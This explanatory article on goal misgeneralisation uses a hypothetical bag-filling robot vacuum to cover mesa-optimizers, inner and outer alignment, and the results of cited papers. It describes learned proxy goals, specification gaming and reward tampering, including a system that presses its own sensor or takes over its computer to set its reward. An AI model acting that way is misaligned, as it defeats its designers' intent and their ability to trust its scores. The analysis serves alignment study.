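# Goal misgeneralisation: the robot vacuum that fills its bag instead of cleaning the room

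## The cleaning robot and the terms needed to discuss it

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine learning system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though they gave it correct feedback in training. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates goal misgeneralisation. Its designers' intended goal is a floor with less dust on it. The robot cleans well in training, so they put it on sale. But it has learned to fill its dust bag, which nobody noticed because the easiest way to fill the bag in the training homes was to clean the floor. When a customer with potted plants switches the robot on, it heads for the pots, because soil fills the bag faster than floor dust does. Filling the bag is a proxy objective, one that goes along with the intended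 goal in training but can diverge from it elsewhere.

### The original example

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this robot, a hypothetical cleaner that optimises the amount of dust in its vacuum. In training, the easiest way to get dust into the machine is to vacuum it off the floor, so the robot cleans well and earns a good score. If it later finds a more effective way to acquire dust, such as vacuuming the soil in a potted plant, it stops behaving as its designers wished.

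The cleaning robot is a thought experiment. The paper reports no trained robot and doesn't estimate how often training would produce one that fills its bag. The analysis assumes a robot that already has the faulty objective and considers what would follow. It leaves out many details, such as how the robot discovers the soil, and the example works only if the robot's objective counts soil as dust. The paper's conclusion describes the whole analysis as "still only speculative". The example can help explain the failure, but evidence that it happens has to come from trained systems. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they believed to be the first explicit demonstrations, in agents that play simple video games.

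The LessWrong post *Three scenarios of pseudo-alignment* retells the story with a robot that clears crumbs off a kitchen table and optimises the number of crumbs inside its vacuum cleaner. Once in use, it breaks cookies and vacuums up the pieces. This is slightly worse than what the original robot does, because this robot creates the mess it collects, while the original collects soil that was already in the pot.

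### How reinforcement learning would train the robot

The natural way to train such a robot is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take actions in an environment that maximise a given reward. At each moment the robot receives information about the room from its sensors and takes an action, such as driving forward, turning or switching on the suction. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out more or less random, so the robot's first trips around the room are aimless.

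The designers also supply a training reward, a function R that takes the state of the room, the robot's action and the state that follows, and returns a number as a score. For the cleaning robot, R might be the grams of dust removed from the floor since the last step, with no credit for dust that the robot only moves around. A step that clears two grams earns 2, and a step spent bumping into a chair earns 0. After a batch of attempts, the learning algorithm changes the weights slightly so that actions which led to high total reward become more likely. The robot then tries again, and this loop repeats a very large number of times. Koch and colleagues, for example, trained their game-playing agents for 200 million steps each by default.

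Once the designers stop adjusting the weights and ship the robot, the training reward plays no further part in what it does. Nobody measures the dust on a customer's floor, and if somebody did, the result would not reach the robot. Its actions depend on the weights that training produced. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a finished system's actions no longer depend directly on the objective its designers used to train it.

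The training distribution is the range of situations the robot meets in training and how often each occurs. Customers' homes will differ from it in some respects, and any such difference is a distribution shift. Most shifts are harmless. For example, a robot trained on oak floors may cope well with pine. The potted plant is a harmful shift if the robot has the wrong objective.

In the standard form of the example, the designers want a cleaner floor and reward the robot for a cleaner floor, so the training reward correctly measures the intended goal. If they had rewarded the weight of the bag instead, the reward itself would be wrong. That problem is reward misspecification, a different failure with different remedies.

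### Why training selects behaviour and not the objective behind it

A correct reward can leave a robot with an incorrect objective because the training loop uses only the robot's actions and the scores that followed them, not the robot's reasons for acting. The designers choose the training reward, but they never enter an objective into the network by hand. The learned objective, meaning the goal that the trained system's behaviour or internal computation in fact serves, is a by-product of whichever weights scored well.

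Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe this in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Each setting θ of a model's weights gives a function from inputs to outputs, and training looks for a setting whose function does well on the training data according to a scoring rule. Misgeneralisation becomes possible when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

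Let θ₁ be a robot that cleans floors and θ₂ a robot that fills its bag. In a home where all the accessible dirt is on the floor, both drive to the dust and vacuum it up. They collect the same reward, so training does not push the weights from θ₂ towards θ₁. Further practice in the same homes would not distinguish the two robots, because that requires a situation in which they act differently.

Even training data that in principle identify the right objective may fail to produce a system that has it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button and a lamp. In their training environment, pressing the button always turns on the lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A careful observer could work out that the lamp is what counts, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. But a system that maximises button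 presses and a system that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Training selects a system by its output, so the timing of the reward need not affect which of the two it produces.

Engineers can of course try to examine a network's internals by other means. The ordinary training loop does not include any such examination.

### Mesa-optimizers

The robot in the original passage is an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues define as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta".

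A mesa-optimizing vacuum cleaner would contain something like a planner, which would predict how various routes through the house would change the contents of the bag and choose the route with the best predicted result. A robot could also manage with learned reflexes, such as turning towards grey patches and running the suction over them. It would not be a mesa-optimizer, even if it behaved much like the first robot, because the definition concerns internal structure. Most image classifiers, for instance, are produced by optimisation but do not optimise anything themselves. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running an optimisation algorithm, not a small agent hidden inside it.

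The paper draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, and it produced human brains, which make plans. But people generally don't plan to spread their genes, and some choose not to have children. In this analogy, evolution is the outer search and the brain is the mesa-optimizer, with its own objectives. According to a footnote, the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

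For mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues state the point about selection in two lines. They assume, for simplicity, that the trained system finds the best possible policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The lower line describes the robot. Given its weights θ, it follows the policy π with the highest expected score on its internal objective, O_mesa, which here is dust in the bag. The upper line describes training, which selects the weights whose policy has the highest expected score on the training reward, O_base. O_mesa does not appear in the upper line, so it affects the choice of weights only through the policy it produces. Training therefore does not penalise a wrong O_mesa as long as the policy scores well on O_base during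 training.

### Inner and outer alignment

The same paper divides the task of getting a system to pursue the right goal into two problems. Outer alignment means making the training reward match what the designers intend, and inner alignment means making the objective inside a mesa-optimizer match the training reward. The bag-filling robot passes on outer alignment, because its designers rewarded the right thing, but fails on inner alignment. The paper calls such a robot "pseudo-aligned" because its objective agrees with the reward on the training data but not in all the other situations it may meet. A "robustly aligned" robot would still pursue the rewarded objective in the home with the plants. Strictly, a robot made of reflexes has no inner alignment problem, since it has no internal objective to align.

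*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a short notice from CHAI, a research centre for human-compatible AI, summarises an essay in which the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticises this division. Turner argues against a three-step strategy: write down what we want in a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), train on it, and get the AI to care exclusively about optimising that function. He claims that every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The criticism has some force for the vacuum cleaner. The owner needs a robot that cleans floors and leaves the plants alone, and it is not obvious that such a robot must carry an exact copy of the training reward inside it. The two terms are still useful for saying where a fault lies, whether or not dividing the work this way is a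 good plan.

### The name "goal misgeneralisation"

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a learned model behaving as though it were optimising an unintended goal, although it received correct feedback during training. "Misgeneralisation" refers to a failure in how the system extends what it learned to new cases. In goal misgeneralisation, the system's capabilities carry over but the intended goal does not. A robot that gets wedged under the sofa in an unfamiliar house has also generalised badly, but this is a capability failure because the robot pursues nothing competently.

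People have discussed goal misgeneralisation publicly outside academic journals since at least 2016, before it had that name. One early term was "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace, partly because it carried anthropomorphic connotations. In 2018 Jan Leike and co-authors wrote of a "reward-result gap", the difference between the objective used to train a system and the one it appears to pursue. Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defined two more terms. An agent has "capability robustness" if it performs well on its apparent objective even outside the training distribution, and "objective robustness" if that apparent objective is still the right one there.

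In the first version of their paper, in 2021, Koch and colleagues adopted the term "objective robustness failure" for the bag-filling type of error. The conference version appeared a year later, with a changed list of authors, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, had proposed the new term, and his own paper with Varma and others used it too. According to the revised text, the 2022 paper switched terms to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. Older papers and posts still use "objective robustness", and a failure of it usually means goal misgeneralisation, though researchers differ over the exact definition.

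The newer term, goal misgeneralisation, also covers more than the original robot did. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues say it can occur without mesa-optimization, and they do not claim to have found a mesa-optimizer in their experiments. A vacuum cleaner that has no planner but moves competently from pot to pot by reflex would count.

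## Why filling the bag and cleaning the floor look alike until a plant appears

Whether a bag-filling robot behaves differently from a floor-cleaning one depends on what is in the home and how long the robot can run. An example with invented round numbers makes this easy to check.

### Two robots with a 25-minute battery

The floor of a home holds 60 g of dust, which a robot can vacuum up at 2 g a minute. Some homes also have a potted plant with 500 g of soil, which the robot can vacuum up at 20 g a minute.

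Two robots work in these homes. The cleaner learned the intended goal, so it tries to leave as little dust on the floor as possible and ignores the pot. The bag-filler tries to get as much dust as possible into its bag, and counts soil as dust. For simplicity, both robots plan perfectly, driving takes no time, the bag never gets full, and dust can leave the floor only by going into the bag. The designers score each run once, when the battery runs out, by how many grams of dust have gone from the floor. Soil in the pot does not affect the score.

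Suppose the battery lasts 25 minutes and there is no plant. The floor is then the only source of dust, so both robots vacuum it for 25 minutes. Each collects 50 g, leaves 10 g behind and scores 50, so the designers couldn't tell the robots apart however many such runs they watched.

In a home with a plant, a minute at the pot puts ten times as much into the bag as a minute on the floor. The bag-filler goes to the pot and stays there, because collecting 500 g at 20 g a minute takes exactly 25 minutes. It finishes with 500 g of soil and no floor dust, so it scores 0. The cleaner takes 50 g off the floor, as before. The bag-filler does very well by its own objective, collecting ten times its usual amount.

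### A longer battery hides the difference again

Now suppose the battery lasts 60 minutes. The bag-filler empties the pot in 25 minutes, then cleans the whole floor in another 30, because the floor dust is the only thing left to collect. It stops after 55 minutes with 560 g in the bag. The cleaner finishes the floor in 30 minutes and stops. Both robots leave the floor clean and score 60, even though the bag-filler has removed all the plant's soil.

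If the reward counts only the dust left on the floor, both robots get the same reward in this home, so it gives no signal against emptying the pot. Training in a thousand homes like it would not push the bag-filler towards leaving plants alone. The results below are for several batteries, always with a plant in the home.

| Battery | Floor dust the cleaner removes | Soil the bag-filler takes | Floor dust the bag-filler removes | Difference in score |
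|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 g | 200 g | 0 g | 20 |
| 25 minutes | 50 g | 500 g | 0 g | 50 |
| 40 minutes | 60 g | 500 g | 30 g | 30 |
| 60 minutes | 60 g | 500 g | 60 g | 0 |

The difference is largest, at 50, for batteries that last between 25 and 30 minutes. It then shrinks by 2 for every extra minute and disappears at 55 minutes.

Putting plants in the training homes is therefore not enough to teach the robot the difference between filling the bag and cleaning the floor. The robot must also earn less reward when it uses a plant to fill its bag. In this example, it earns less because the plant takes up time it needs to clean the floor, but with a big enough battery it has time for both.

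The timing of the reward matters too. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, counting later ones slightly less than earlier ones. Suppose the designers rewarded the robot for each gram of dust as it left the floor, and discounted by 1% a minute. In the 60-minute home, the cleaner would receive about 52 and the bag-filler, which reaches the floor 25 minutes later, about 40. This gap would create training pressure to change the bag-filler, but the plant would still not be safe, because a robot that cleaned the floor first and emptied the pot afterwards would receive the full 52. Neither version of the reward includes a penalty for harming the plant, so either would protect it only by accident.

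### The causal graph

Hubinger and colleagues explain the agreement in training with a causal graph, where each node is a feature of the task and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. In their graphs every arrow is positive, so more of the cause brings more of the effect. Two of the nodes are the training reward and the learned objective. A robot with the wrong objective can look right in training only if some node X increases both the reward and the objective there. X may be a third feature of the task or one of those two nodes.

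The bag-filling robot is an example of instrumental alignment. Training rewards it for cleaning the floor, but it cleans as a means to a full bag. It will keep cleaning as long as that is the best available way to fill the bag.

In side-effect alignment, causation runs the other way, from the learned objective to the training reward. The paper's example is a robot that tries to maximise the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It earns a good score because sweeping makes the floor cleaner, but the clean floor is only a by-product. If the robot later gets the chance to scatter the dust it has swept up, it will do so in order to sweep a dusty floor again. The bag-filler fails differently, by neglecting the floor when it finds a richer source of dust.

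In the general case, which the paper calls proxy alignment, the proxy and the intended goal need only share a cause. For example, a robot might learn the objective of keeping its motor warm. Vacuuming warms the motor and cleans the floor, though neither result causes the other. The robot vacuums to warm its motor, and the floor gets clean as a side effect. In a home with a radiator, it might park against the radiator instead of vacuuming.

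In the graph for the training homes, "vacuuming the floor" has arrows to "less dust on the floor" and "dust in the bag", and nothing else has an arrow to "dust in the bag". The potted plant adds one node, "vacuuming the pot", which has an arrow to "dust in the bag" but none to "less dust on the floor". The bag-filler now has two ways to raise its objective, and the new one works ten times as fast. Runs in homes without plants could not have shown the designers that "vacuuming the pot" has no arrow to "less dust on the floor".

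Drawn this way, the bag-filler looks like a case of shared cause, because vacuuming both cleans the floor and fills the bag, and the clean floor does not itself fill the bag. Hubinger and colleagues, however, use the example to illustrate instrumental alignment. Which label fits depends on how finely one divides the nodes, but the failure is the same under either.

The arrows also don't show rates or limits. The graph with the plant is the same for the 25-minute battery and the 60-minute battery, yet the bag-filler leaves the floor dirty in one case and spotless in the other. The graph shows why the two objectives agree in training and how a new situation can make them diverge, but we need the rates and limits to work out whether that divergence leaves the floor any dirtier.

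This account also assumes that the robot knows its options. A robot with the wrong objective can perform well because of a mistake or gap in its reasoning, which Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment. They imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It cleans diligently until it discovers its mistake. In a version they consider perhaps more realistic, a system starts with a simple strategy that suits its designers and only later works out a complicated one that does not.

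Suppose a bag-filler trains in a home with a plant and a 25-minute battery, but has not yet discovered that it can get at the soil. It cleans the floor, removes 50 g and earns the same score as the cleaner. Even with the plant and the short battery, training can't distinguish the two robots until the bag-filler tries the pot.

### Homes that separate the two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version of the contrast for agents that train in many game levels. A level is one fully specified situation. For the robot, it would be one home with its layout, dust and plants, along with the robot's battery.

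Write V(π; h) for the score that policy π can expect in home h on the intended goal, and Ṽ(π; h) for the score it can expect there on the proxy objective. The home is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde V(\pi;h) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi;h)$$

In a non-distinguishing home, training never discourages perfect pursuit of the proxy. The home without a plant is non-distinguishing because the best way to fill the bag there is to clean the floor. The home with a plant and a 60-minute battery is also non-distinguishing when the designers score only the final state of the floor, because every policy that gets all 560 g into the bag has also cleared the floor by the end.

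The home is distinguishing, by a margin C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal:

$$V(\pi;h) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';h) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} \tilde V(\pi;h)$$

With a plant and a 25-minute battery, the bag-filler scores 0 where 50 was possible. That home is distinguishing for any C below 50.

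The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". Suppose the bag-filler again has a 60-minute battery, but its bag holds only 500 g. It can fill the bag with soil and leave all 60 g of dust on the floor, or it can take the dust first and top up with 440 g of soil, which takes 52 minutes in total. Both plans end with a full bag, so both are best for the proxy, but only the second gets full marks for cleaning. The word "possibly" covers this case: the home counts as distinguishing because a bag-filler might behave badly there, even though a particular bag-filler might get a perfect score.

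Some homes may belong to neither class, because the bag-filler loses a little on the intended goal but never more than C. Every home falls into one class or the other only when C is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these classes to describe the kind of distribution shift that makes goal misgeneralisation a danger. A share α of homes is distinguishing in training, and a larger share β is distinguishing in use. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one, so the robot hardly ever encounters a distinguishing home until after training. A company that tests its vacuum cleaners in laboratory flats without plants and sells them to people with many houseplants would be close to that case.

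### How a few plants can fail to matter

If α is exactly zero, the bag-filler earns the best possible score in training, so the rewards can't rule it out. Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that adding a few plants may not rule it out either, because real training stops before it reaches the exact optimum.

The theorem measures scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that training delivers some policy within a tolerance ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy meets three conditions:

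- its average training score is within ε of the best;
- in use, it pursues the proxy perfectly;
- in use, its average score on the intended goal is more than β times C below the best.

For example, suppose every robot has a 25-minute battery and its score in grams is divided by 50, so that the best possible score in any home is 1. One training home in 200 has a plant, so α is 0.005. Training stops once the robot is within 1% of the best score, so ε is 0.01.

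Over 200 training homes, the cleaner removes 200 × 50 = 10,000 g of dust. The bag-filler removes 50 g in each of the 199 homes without a plant and nothing in the home with one, for a total of 9,950 g. Its average score is 0.995, so training that accepts any score above 0.99 can accept the bag-filler.

When the robots go on sale, half the customers have plants, so β is 0.5. The bag-filler still scores 1 in homes without plants but scores 0 in the others, so its average falls to 0.5. That is 25 g of dust removed per home, compared with 50 g for the cleaner. In training, the same fault lowered its average by only half of one per cent.

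The proof follows the same steps with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere, choosing a harmful way to do so wherever one exists. By definition, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing homes. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing home, because scores run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing homes make up a share α of training, so the average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, the policy loses more than C in each distinguishing home, and those homes now make up a share β.

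The cleaner and the bag-filler both score within 1% of the best, and the theorem doesn't establish which one training will produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralisation, but they do not model inductive bias, which would tip training towards one policy or the other. Their result is useful mainly because it shows that a 99.5% score in varied homes doesn't prove a robot has learned to clean floors.

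The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety when α is above ε. If one training home in 50 had a plant, the full bag-filler would score 0.98 and fail the 1% test. But a robot that emptied the pot in only half of those homes, such as those where the pot stands near its charging dock, would score 0.99 and pass. The size of the loss in each home also matters. With a 40-minute battery, the bag-filler still removes half of the floor dust in homes with plants, so having plants in one home in 50 would lower its score only to 0.99, and it would pass.

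Some evidence suggests that trained systems can keep relying on a proxy even when it is imperfect during training. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and it still relied on the location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around one corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training failed in two of their three maze games until about a tenth of the levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. They propose a remedy called minimax regret, which looks for the situations where a policy falls furthest short.

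Their setting also assumes that the reward remains reliable in the distinguishing homes. That assumption may fail in a home with a plant. If the robot is rewarded for each gram of dirt it removes, it could earn reward by knocking soil on to the floor and vacuuming it up, since the designers may never have considered where the dirt came from. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward in unusual homes, which are also the homes that reveal the robot's objective.

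### Why correct data may not identify the goal

Machine learning researchers use the term unidentifiability when data doesn't contain enough information to single out one concept. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in a maze. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. In those mazes, a reward for reaching something red would give the same scores. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects. It may also get lost, which would be a capability failure.

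In homes without plants, many objectives fit the robot's behaviour equally well. It could be pursuing less dust on the floor, more dust in the bag or, if vacuuming is the only way to warm its motor, a warm motor. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because many wrong objectives are indistinguishable from the right one in training, most mesa-optimizers that score well will have a wrong objective.

The list shows that a good score is weak evidence of the right objective, but the step to "most" needs more support. We can't infer how often training produces each objective from the number of objectives that fit. A training method that strongly favoured one objective, whether the intended goal or a particular proxy, would usually find it, however many others also fit.

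A similar problem was already known in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Several different rewards usually explain the same behaviour, so behaviour alone rarely shows which is correct. Hubinger and colleagues expect a solution there to carry over, at least in part, to learned objectives. They point to Amin and Singh's proposal to choose new environments adaptively from a range. For the vacuum cleaner, this could mean noticing that "clean floor" and "full bag" both fit the results so far, and looking for a home where they would lead to different behaviour.

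Varying the furniture in training would not show which goal the robot has learned. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, and some proxy must match the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Even then, the agent might learn the intended goal. Training in a thousand homes with different furniture but no plants would satisfy both conditions, and the designers would still not find out what the robot does with soil. The robot would learn to get round sofas it had never seen, so if it had learned the wrong goal, it would pursue that goal more competently in new homes.

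### When the data could expose the proxy and training still keeps it

In the lamp-and-button example from Hubinger and colleagues, the ten-second delay shows that the reward is for the light, but an agent that wants to press the button earns exactly as much as one that wants light. The situation is therefore non-distinguishing, in the sense used above, even though it contains the information needed to identify the goal.

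The vacuum cleaner can have the same problem. Suppose that dust spends ten seconds in the hose before it drops into the bag, and that the designers reward each gram as it leaves the floor. The reward then always arrives before the bag gets any heavier, so anyone who studied the timing would see that the designers were not rewarding a full bag. But the bag-filler still vacuums the floor exactly as the cleaner does and collects the same rewards at the same moments. Adding more runs to the log would make the observer more certain of what the designers were rewarding, but it would not change the bag-filler.

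A home where the two policies earn different amounts would help distinguish them. In the lamp example, that could be a home with a faulty button and a working switch. The agent whose goal is light would move to the switch, while the agent whose goal is button presses would stay at the button and earn nothing.

This argument depends on training selecting the agent by its output. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a different design, in which engineers build the planner by hand and train a separate part of the system to predict the reward. A predictor that expected the reward at the moment of the press would then be wrong by ten seconds every time, and training would correct it even if the resulting behaviour was already perfect. In the vacuum cleaner, a predictor that tied the reward to the weight of the bag would make a similar error, which training could also correct. But if the training data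 never include a plant, a predictor can match every reward in them and still be wrong about soil.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, defines goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same set of best policies on every training distribution the designers can use. This definition helps to separate what the reward can correct from what a person could find out by watching.

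This condition is stricter than the one for a non-distinguishing home. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that every best policy for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, while Friedl and colleagues also require that every best policy for the intended goal is best for the proxy.

In the home with the plant and the 60-minute battery, every perfect bag-filler is also a perfect cleaner, so the home is non-distinguishing. But a robot that cleans the floor and leaves the pot alone is a perfect cleaner and a poor bag-filler, because it misses 500 g of soil it could have collected. A training environment made up of such homes is therefore not ambiguous. In a home without a plant, exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals.

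In homes without plants, somebody watching the robot can't tell which of the two goals it has, even if it behaves perfectly. In the 60-minute home, a designer who looks only at the scores still can't tell the robots apart, but the watcher sometimes can. If the robot leaves the soil in the pot, it isn't a competent bag-filler. If it takes the soil, the watcher can't be sure of its goal, because what happens to the pot doesn't affect the score and some floor-cleaning policies might empty it too.

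Friedl and colleagues then prove an impossibility result, Lemma 1, under three assumptions. The first is that the training method may return any agent that behaves optimally on all the training distributions. The second is that the environment is ambiguous between the training reward and some other goal. The third is that in some new situation, every agent that pursues the other goal perfectly does very badly on the reward. Under these assumptions, training may return an agent that misgeneralises.

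The proof uses a robot that fills its bag perfectly in every possible home. In the training homes, filling the bag perfectly also means cleaning perfectly, so training may return this robot. In a home with a plant, and with a battery that lasts 25 minutes, the robot leaves all the dust on the floor.

Unlike Theorem 1, this argument holds even if training must reach the best possible score. The bag-filler reaches exactly that score, so longer training or a better optimiser would not exclude it. Theorem 1 covers the case where revealing homes occur in training but are too rare to change the average score much.

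Although Friedl and colleagues assume that the two goals have identical sets of best policies, their proof uses only the fact that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the reward. The same reasoning therefore applies to a robot that has trained entirely in homes with plants and with a 60-minute battery. It may empty every pot and still earn a perfect score. The distribution shift comes years later, when the battery wears out and lasts only 25 minutes. If the owner has kept refilling the pot, the robot will now spend each run on the soil and never reach the floor.

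Like Theorem 1, the lemma shows that training may go wrong. This result depends on the assumption that the method may return any of the robots that tie for the best score. The lemma would not apply to a method that reliably chose the cleaner from the tied robots, even if it trained the robot in the same homes with the same reward.

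## How to tell a wrong learned goal from a wrong reward, a perception error or a tampered sensor

Suppose an owner comes home to find a flowerpot empty and the robot's bag full of soil. A robot that learned to fill its bag would do this, but so would robots with other faults. The designers need to know which fault the robot has, because the repair for one fault can leave another unfixed or make it worse.

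### Four explanations for an empty flowerpot

The standard example is a case of goal misgeneralisation because the designers rewarded the robot for reducing the dust on the floor, but it learned to fill its bag.

Alternatively, the designers may have misspecified the training reward by taking it from a scale under the bag. A gram of soil then earns as much reward as a gram of floor dust, so a robot that empties the plant pot is doing what the designers rewarded.

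The robot may also make a perception error, where it aims at a clean floor but misjudges what is in front of it. For example, the top of a low planter is flat, brown and covered in loose particles, so the robot takes it for a dirty patch of floor.

Or the robot may aim at a clean floor, recognise the planter, and empty it anyway. Dust has collected around the plant, and the quickest way to remove it is to run the nozzle over everything there, including the soil. The lost soil is then a harmful side effect of cleaning, which nothing in training discouraged because the reward didn't depend on the plant's condition.

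Another robot tampers with its sensor. It never touches the pot, but presses down on the scale under its bag, so the reading goes up while the bag stays empty.

| Explanation | Observation or test that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Learned objective of filling the bag, correct reward | The reward formula gives nothing for soil from the pot. When the designers connect the hose to a bin outside the robot, it stops vacuuming, because vacuuming no longer fills the bag. |
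| Reward taken from the bag's weight | The designers apply the reward formula to a recording of the robot emptying the pot, and the formula gives a high score. |
| Soil mistaken for floor dust | The designers correct the robot's map so that it marks the pot as "not floor". The robot then leaves the pot alone and carries on cleaning. |
| Side effect that the reward never counted | The designers clear the dust from around the plant by hand. The robot then has no reason to go there and ignores the soil. |
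| Pressing on the bag sensor | The designers weigh the bag on a separate scale, and it is lighter than the robot's own reading. |

A robot can have both a wrong reward and a wrong learned goal. If it was trained on the bag's weight, it may well have learned to fill its bag, and then it too would stop vacuuming when the hose leads elsewhere. The recording shows whether the reward is at fault, and the hose test gives evidence about the robot's objective.

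The hose test works only on a robot that notices its bag is no longer filling and changes its plans. A robot that runs on reflexes would go on vacuuming whatever it had learned to vacuum. The map test has a similar limit, because a robot controlled by a single neural network may have no separate map to correct.

In a robot like that, it can be hard to tell a perception error from a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a robot with the right objective that makes mistakes from one with the wrong objective. But they also describe "approximate alignment", in which the internal objective only approximates the rewarded one because the network can't represent the rewarded one exactly. A robot whose objective is "less loose brown material on flat surfaces" fits that description. Engineers could describe it either as mistaking soil for dust or as having a slightly wrong goal.

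### When the reward is at fault

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The researchers had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

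A fuller reward for the Lego task would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to line up with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these criteria.

A reward can be called correct only relative to a stated goal, so the ruined plant in the side-effect case may also reflect a missed criterion. If the intended goal is only a floor with less dust, the reward is correct and the damage to the plant falls outside that goal. If the designers also wanted the robot to leave the owner's belongings intact, the reward is misspecified because it omits that criterion.

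### Two robots that scatter dust

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn that designers often get what they ask for. They write in a footnote that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a version from University of Washington lecture slides (2022), the agent repeatedly dumps dirt and cleans it up.

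The sweep-counting robot described earlier scatters dust so that it can sweep again, as Russell and Norvig's agent does, but its fault lies in the learned objective rather than the reward. Russell and Norvig's agent scores well on the measure its designers chose, so more training would make it better at fetching dirt. The sweep-counter's designers rewarded a clean floor. If it had been able to scatter dust in training and had left the floor dirtier, it would have lost reward.

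When the scattering began is therefore a useful clue. If it began during training and the score rose with it, the designers should look at the reward. If it began only after the sale, when the robot could first scatter dust, they should suspect the learned objective. A faulty reward could still be involved, because the robot may never have had the chance to exploit it during training.

The home used for the earlier calculations shows how a reward for "dust removed" goes wrong. With a 60-minute battery, one robot clears the 60 g of floor dust in 30 minutes and stops. Another clears the floor, tips the 60 g back out, and clears it again in the remaining 30 minutes, since tipping takes no time.

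| Reward | Cleans once | Tips the dust out and cleans again |
|---|---|---|
| Grams picked up from the floor | 60 | 120 |
| Grams on the floor at the start minus grams at the end | 60 | 60 |
| Minus the average grams on the floor in each minute, added up | −900 | −1,800 |

The top row pays double for the pointless work because it counts dust leaving the floor but ignores dust going back. Let D_t be the dust on the floor after minute t, and T the last minute. A reward that also subtracts the dust that returns adds up to

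$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(D_{t-1}-D_t)=D_0-D_T$$

The amounts in between cancel, so the reward depends only on the dust remaining at the end, and scattering dust and collecting it again earns nothing extra.

The two robots still rank equally in the middle row, since both leave a clean floor. The robot that cleans once ranks higher in the bottom row, because the other leaves dust for longer. Course slides from Drake University similarly contrast measuring the dirt cleaned in an eight-hour shift with awarding one point per clean square per time step and deducting one point per move. The slides recommend basing the measure on the outcome wanted in the environment.

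"Dust remaining" is the better reward, but it costs more to measure. Russell and Norvig note that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. A company could put a cheap scale under the bag, whereas measuring the floor might take cameras in every training home. Cameras also have blind spots, so a robot could earn the full reward by pushing dust under a rug.

### When the robot presses on the sensor

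Designers usually assume that an agent's actions can't affect how its reward is calculated. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in the real world, where every reward has a physical form, such as a function stored on a computer. They call it reward tampering when an agent interferes with that physical form. In their extreme example, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

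Pressing on the scale is a small version of this if the training reward comes from the scale. Each press then raises the robot's score, so training makes pressing more likely. After the sale, the robot is no longer scored, so if it still presses, it does so out of habit or because its learned objective is a high reading.

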